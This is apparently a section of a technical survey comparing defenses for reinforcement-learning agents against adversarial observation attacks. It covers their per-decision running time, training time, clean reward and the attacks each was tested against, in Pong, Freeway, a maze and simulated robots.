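Here e is an upper limit on the error in the agent's Q-function. Φ is the attacker's modeling error, measured by its effect on the expected reward and future value at the state and action where that effect is smallest. At γ = 0.99, Φ must be about four times e, so the agent has to know its environment considerably better than the attacker. If the attacker's simulation is perfect, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, which is consistent with the limit on illusory attacks.

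The method suits small environments where the agent visits the same states many times. It would need substantial changes for camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. A SHIFT attacker also has a clean copy of the environment to learn from, so the defender's model may be no better than the attacker's.

Rani and Franceschetti also describe an older countermeasure called watermarking, in which the agent adds a small secret signal to its actions and checks that the signal's effect appears in the observations. This exposes an attacker who replays recordings. But an attacker who sees each action and simulates its effect, as in the perfect illusory attack, would reproduce the signal's effect too.

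## Running time, training time and clean reward compared with trained defenses

Trained defenses such as SA-DQN do all their extra computation before deployment. A belief set, a diffusion model or a detector adds computation to every decision, which may then take longer than the environment allows. A defense may also lengthen training and reduce the reward earned when nobody attacks.

### Time per decision

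Sun and Zheng timed their agents on a desktop computer with one RTX 3090 graphics card. DP-DQN-O uses the full diffusion model, and DP-DQN-F uses the distilled one.

| Environment | Agent | Decisions per second | Milliseconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 502 | 2.0 |
| Pong | WocaR | 635 | 1.6 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 93 | 10.8 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 6.6 | 152 |
| Maze | SA-DQN | 607 | 1.6 |
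| Maze | WocaR | 721 | 1.4 |
| Maze | BP-DQN | 192 | 5.2 |

At normal speed, an Atari game requires 15 decisions per second, or one every 67 ms. DP-DQN-O takes 152 ms per decision, in which time the game would advance nine frames. The simulator waits for the agent to act, so DP-DQN-O's published scores do not reflect this delay. In a live game, the agent would have to act less often or on old screens, and its score would probably fall.

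DP-DQN-F easily meets the deadline on this hardware. On a chip ten times slower, it would take 108 ms and miss the deadline, while SA-DQN would take 20 ms.

Sun and Zheng don't state how many reverse steps they timed. If DP-DQN-O's figure is for 10 steps, the 30 steps they used against attacks at 15/255 would take about 0.45 seconds. If DP-DQN-F's figure is for one step, four steps would take roughly 40 ms, which is still fast enough. A graphics card can clean the four images in parallel, but the reverse steps must run in order, so using fewer steps saves a lot of time.

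Small differences in the table mean little, because the speeds of SA-DQN and WocaR differ by about a quarter in Pong even though both run the same kind of network once per decision.

### How the maximin search grows

Venkatesh and colleagues timed the belief update and the maximin search together, and compared them with a plain agent's choice of action.

| Environment | Candidates searched | Plain agent | Maximin agent | Ratio |
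|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Cells in the belief set | 0.0080 ms | 0.0548 ms | 6.8 |
| Continuous grid | 9 points in a rectangle | 0.0352 ms | 0.0810 ms | 2.3 |
| CartPole | 16 points in a box | 0.0337 ms | 1.14 ms | 34 |

The ratio jumps from 2.3 to 34 probably because the belief update takes much longer on CartPole. On the continuous grid, the program only slides a rectangle, but on CartPole it runs ranges of four coordinates through the equations of motion. The number of candidates can't explain the jump, since a network can score 16 points almost as quickly as nine. Even so, 1.14 ms is a small part of the 20 ms that each CartPole step simulates.

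The search becomes a problem as the number of coordinates grows, because with m points along each of d coordinates, the program has to check mᵈ candidates. Two points per coordinate give 16 candidates on CartPole, which has 4 coordinates, and 131,072 on HalfCheetah, which has 17. A version of Ant with 111 coordinates would need about 2.6 × 10³³.

BP-DQN avoids this growth by always using 30 guesses, but these cover a smaller share of the possible states as the number of coordinates rises. CARRL's layer-by-layer bound also avoids checking separate points.

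### The work done by DMBP and the detectors

DMBP runs its network at most 10 times in sequence per decision, once for each reverse step. Each pass handles 50 copies of a short list of numbers, which a graphics card can process together. As a rough estimate, DMBP should therefore be much faster on robot readings than DP-DQN-O is on images. DMBP needs at least ten times as many passes to fill in missing readings, because Yang and Xu use 100 reverse steps for that task and repeat each one.

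Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature test takes about as long as five ordinary passes, roughly three for the gradient calculation and two for running the policy. On the computer that ran SA-DQN in 2 ms, the test would probably add less than 10 ms. A detector that predicts the next frame must run its prediction network at every step, even without an attack. CUSUM itself takes only a few additions, but computing the number it tracks takes additional time.

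### Training time

Sun and Zheng divide their training time into three stages. The table gives hours.

| Environment | Agent | Belief or diffusion model | Plain DQN | Robust policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | – | – | 38 | 38 |
| Pong | WocaR | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 1.5 | 18 | 30 | 49.5 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 1 | 18 | 24 | 43 |
| Maze | SA-DQN | – | – | 3 | 3 |
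| Maze | WocaR | – | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | BP-DQN | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7 | 9.1 |

In Pong, DP-DQN's total training times fall between those of SA-DQN and WocaR. The diffusion model accounts for very little of this time. Most of it goes into the last stage, which cleans frames and simulates attacks while the policy learns. DP-DQN-O takes 30 hours for one million frames, whereas the plain DQN learned from six million in 18 hours.

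In Pong, a plain DQN acting on one cleaned image did almost as well as the full method, so a defender who already had a DQN could train for 1.5 more hours instead of 31.5. BP-DQN has no such shortcut, because a plain DQN acting on one predicted position did poorly in the maze.

SA-DQN's 38 hours of training also provide protection at only one attack budget. Sun and Zheng found that a policy trained for a budget of 1/255 did not withstand larger attacks. Training a separate SA-DQN for each of their three budgets would take 114 hours, and the defender would still have to know which one to deploy.

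### What a defender needs in advance

DMBP, the detectors and the maximin rule all work with an existing policy. The maximin rule protected frozen CartPole networks that had never been trained under attack. S-DQN also keeps its Q-network frozen, but it requires training a denoiser. The full BP-DQN and DP-DQN methods retrain the policy, as do SA-DQN, WocaR, RADIAL and CAR-DQN.

The trained defenses need ε during training, while an exact belief set needs it at every step. The diffusion methods replace ε with a looser requirement. Ada and colleagues report that users have to set DMBP's number of diffusion steps by hand for each size and type of noise. In their comparison, they tried several values at test time and kept the best result, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do.

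Nearly all of these methods also need clean experience. SA-DQN, WocaR, BP-DQN and DP-DQN normally learn in an environment without an attacker. DMBP can learn from recordings alone, but these must be clean too. The diffusion model in DP-DQN needs only clean frames, not whole episodes, so a defender could collect them during several short periods when the sensors were known to be safe.

### Clean reward in Pong and Freeway

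In Pong, robustness reduces clean reward very little. SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL lose nothing, and the largest loss is DP-DQN-O's 1.1 points.

The losses in Freeway are larger than they look, because an agent can earn about 21 points by always moving forward. Only the remaining 13 of the plain DQN's 34 points depend on watching the traffic.

| Agent | Freeway score, no attack | Points lost | Share of the 13 points lost |
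|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 0.6 | 5% |
| WocaR | 31.2 | 2.8 | 22% |
| DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 2.8 | 22% |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 4.0 | 31% |
| DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 5.2 | 40% |

Clean reward doesn't distinguish trained defenses from run-time ones. DP-DQN-F ties with WocaR and does slightly better than SA-DQN, while RADIAL loses almost no reward. S-DQN also kept the full 34 points, in a separate study with fewer episodes.

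DMBP's effect on clean reward is less certain. Yang and Xu's main results include each policy's noise-free score without DMBP, but not with it. In Sun and colleagues' tests with PPO, adding DMBP made no measurable difference. Their table of attack frequencies also lists "no attack" scores for DMBP, but these match the undefended DQN's exactly, so they probably don't measure DMBP.

### Newer trained defenses

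Trained defenses have improved since SA-DQN and WocaR. CAR-DQN, from 2024, changes the training objective but still chooses actions greedily, so each decision takes the same amount of computation as in a plain DQN.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the experience needed to train against an attacker when actions are continuous. In ATLA, the agent and the attacker each need fresh experience from the environment. The paper's method, virtual alternative training (VALT), never trains the attacker separately, because the agent's Q-function already measures how much damage each false observation would do.

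VALT's attacker doesn't always choose the worst observation. In one version, VALT-SOFT, it shows s̃ in state s with probability

ν(s̃ | s) = p(s̃ | s) · exp( −V(s, s̃)/α ) / Z

V(s, s̃) is the value, in the true state s, of acting on s̃. The distribution p is uniform over the ε-ball, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller the constant α, the more strongly the attacker favors observations that lead to low-value actions. Suppose three possible observations lead to actions worth 5, 4 and -2. At α = 2, the attacker picks the third 93% of the time, and at α = 10 only 49% of the time. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this softer attacker makes training more stable. A second version, VALT-EPS, mixes random observations with the worst one a gradient search can find.

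Both versions build on SAC, which is off-policy, meaning it can reuse old experience. The table compares VALT-SOFT with plain SAC and with ATLA, which uses PPO. "Worst" is the lowest average reward under any of eight attacks, including four learned ones.

| Robot | Million steps, ATLA / VALT | Plain SAC, no attack | VALT, no attack | ATLA, worst | VALT, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 / 1 | 10,985 | 5,881 | 3,504 | 3,584 |
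| Hopper | 10 / 0.5 | 3,199 | 3,228 | 1,806 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 10 / 1.5 | 5,866 | 5,604 | 2,359 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 20 / 3 | 6,583 | 6,719 | 2,408 | 2,757 |

VALT-SOFT had a higher worst-case score than ATLA on all four robots, with at most about a seventh of the training experience. Much of that reduction comes from using SAC, and plain SAC still scored 2,979 in the worst case on Hopper. VALT was not always the most robust method. Adding a simple regularizer to SAC gave a better result on Walker2d (5,180), and adding one to PPO gave a better result on Ant (3,196), although the PPO version took 10 million steps.

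Clean reward fell by 46% on HalfCheetah but barely changed on the other robots. VALT used a regularizer on HalfCheetah, and SAC with the same regularizer alone scored 6,350 there, so much of the loss may come from the regularizer and not from the simulated attacker.

VALT uses fewer environment steps, but its training time doesn't fall proportionally because it has to simulate an attack during each update. Using fewer steps matters most when experience comes from a real robot.

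### The defenses side by side

A strong attack in the last column doesn't mean that the defense withstood it.

| Method | What it needs | Running cost | Clean reward | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, WocaR | ε, clean environment, new policy | 1.6–2.0 ms in Pong | Pong 21; Freeway 30.0 and 31.2 | SHIFT |
| RADIAL | ε, clean environment, new policy | One network pass | Pong 21; Freeway 33.4 | PA-AD at 15/255 |
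| CAR-DQN | ε, clean environment, new policy | One network pass | Pong 21 even under PGD at 1/255 | SHIFT |
| VALT | ε, clean environment, new policy | One network pass | About 45% lower on HalfCheetah; within 5% on three other robots | Attackers trained against the finished policy |
| Maximin over an exact set or box | ε, known dynamics | 2.3 to 34 times a plain agent | No loss on CartPole; severe loss on a small grid | Attackers that see the belief set (grid only) |
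| BP-DQN | ε, clean environment, retraining | 5.2 ms in the maze | No measurable loss in the maze | PA-AD at ε = 0.5 |
| DP-DQN-O / F | Clean frames, rough noise level, retraining | 152 / 10.8 ms in Pong | Pong 19.9 / 20.8; Freeway 28.8 / 31.2 | SHIFT |
| DMBP | Clean recordings, first state, rough noise level | Up to 10 network passes in sequence | Pong 21; highway 22.5 instead of 23.3 | SHIFT |
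| Xiong and colleagues' detector and denoiser | Normal recordings, simulated attacks | Detector at every step, denoiser after alarms | 91–100% of the original | Attacker who knew the denoiser, but searched poorly |
| S-DQN | Trained denoiser, noise level | Denoises many noisy copies per decision | Pong 20.4; Freeway 34.0 | Noise-aware PGD at about 13/255 |

Some of the most useful comparisons are missing. Sun and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with DP-DQN and DMBP only under SHIFT, so their results don't show whether CAR-DQN would beat DP-DQN under PGD or PA-AD at 15/255, where the older trained defenses fail. Venkatesh and colleagues did not compare the maximin rule with CAR-DQN, SA-DQN, WocaR or ATLA. Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT only with other trained defenses and undefended agents, so its performance relative to DMBP or a detector is unknown.

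Readers also can't fill these gaps by combining the published scores. DMBP and VALT were both tested on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but Yang and Xu perturb the raw readings for DMBP, while VALT uses noise limits from Zhang and colleagues, who scale the readings first. A noise limit of 0.15 therefore describes a different attack in each paper. DMBP's policies also learned from fixed recordings, while VALT's learned by acting in a simulator.

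### Running the costly step only when necessary

An agent could use a fast policy and call the diffusion model to clean an observation only when a detector raises an alarm. If a plain decision takes 2 ms, detection takes 5 ms and cleaning takes 150 ms, an agent with alarms on 1% of steps would average 8.5 ms per decision. Under a continuous attack, it would need 157 ms per decision and miss the 67 ms deadline. An attacker could also trigger alarms to slow the agent down. Selective cleaning therefore saves energy and computing time, but the hardware must still be fast enough to clean every frame.

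The agent would also act on any altered frame the detector missed. In Freeway, the median-deviation rule and CUSUM missed two attacks at 1/255 that each cut a plain DQN's score to zero.

A trained defense could fill that gap. RADIAL withstands attacks at 1/255 in Freeway. It fails at 15/255, but DP-DQN-F does not, and both detectors catch the attacks at that budget. An agent might use RADIAL by default and switch to a cleaner after an alarm. The evidence for each part comes from a separate test, and the combination could still fail at budgets between 1/255 and 15/255 or because of false alarms.

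The best direct evidence for using the denoiser selectively comes from Xiong and colleagues' robots, which used its output only after the detector raised an alarm. The time saved is limited because the detector is the same kind of network as the denoiser and has to run at every step. If both take equally long, skipping the denoiser saves at most half the defense's running time.

Venkatesh and colleagues proposed using the maximin rule only when the belief set is wide or the gap between the two best Q-values is narrow, but they tested neither trigger. Either trigger would save only the time spent on the search, since the agent must still update its belief set at every step.

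Comparing the two best Q-values takes almost no time, because the agent has already computed them. But an attacker who makes a bad action look clearly best would leave a wide gap between those values, so the agent would not search. The agent could instead search when the stakes are high, measured by max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) over the actions, which SHIFT uses to time its attacks. However, SHIFT computes this at the true state, while the agent would have to use an observation that the attacker may have chosen to make the stakes look low.
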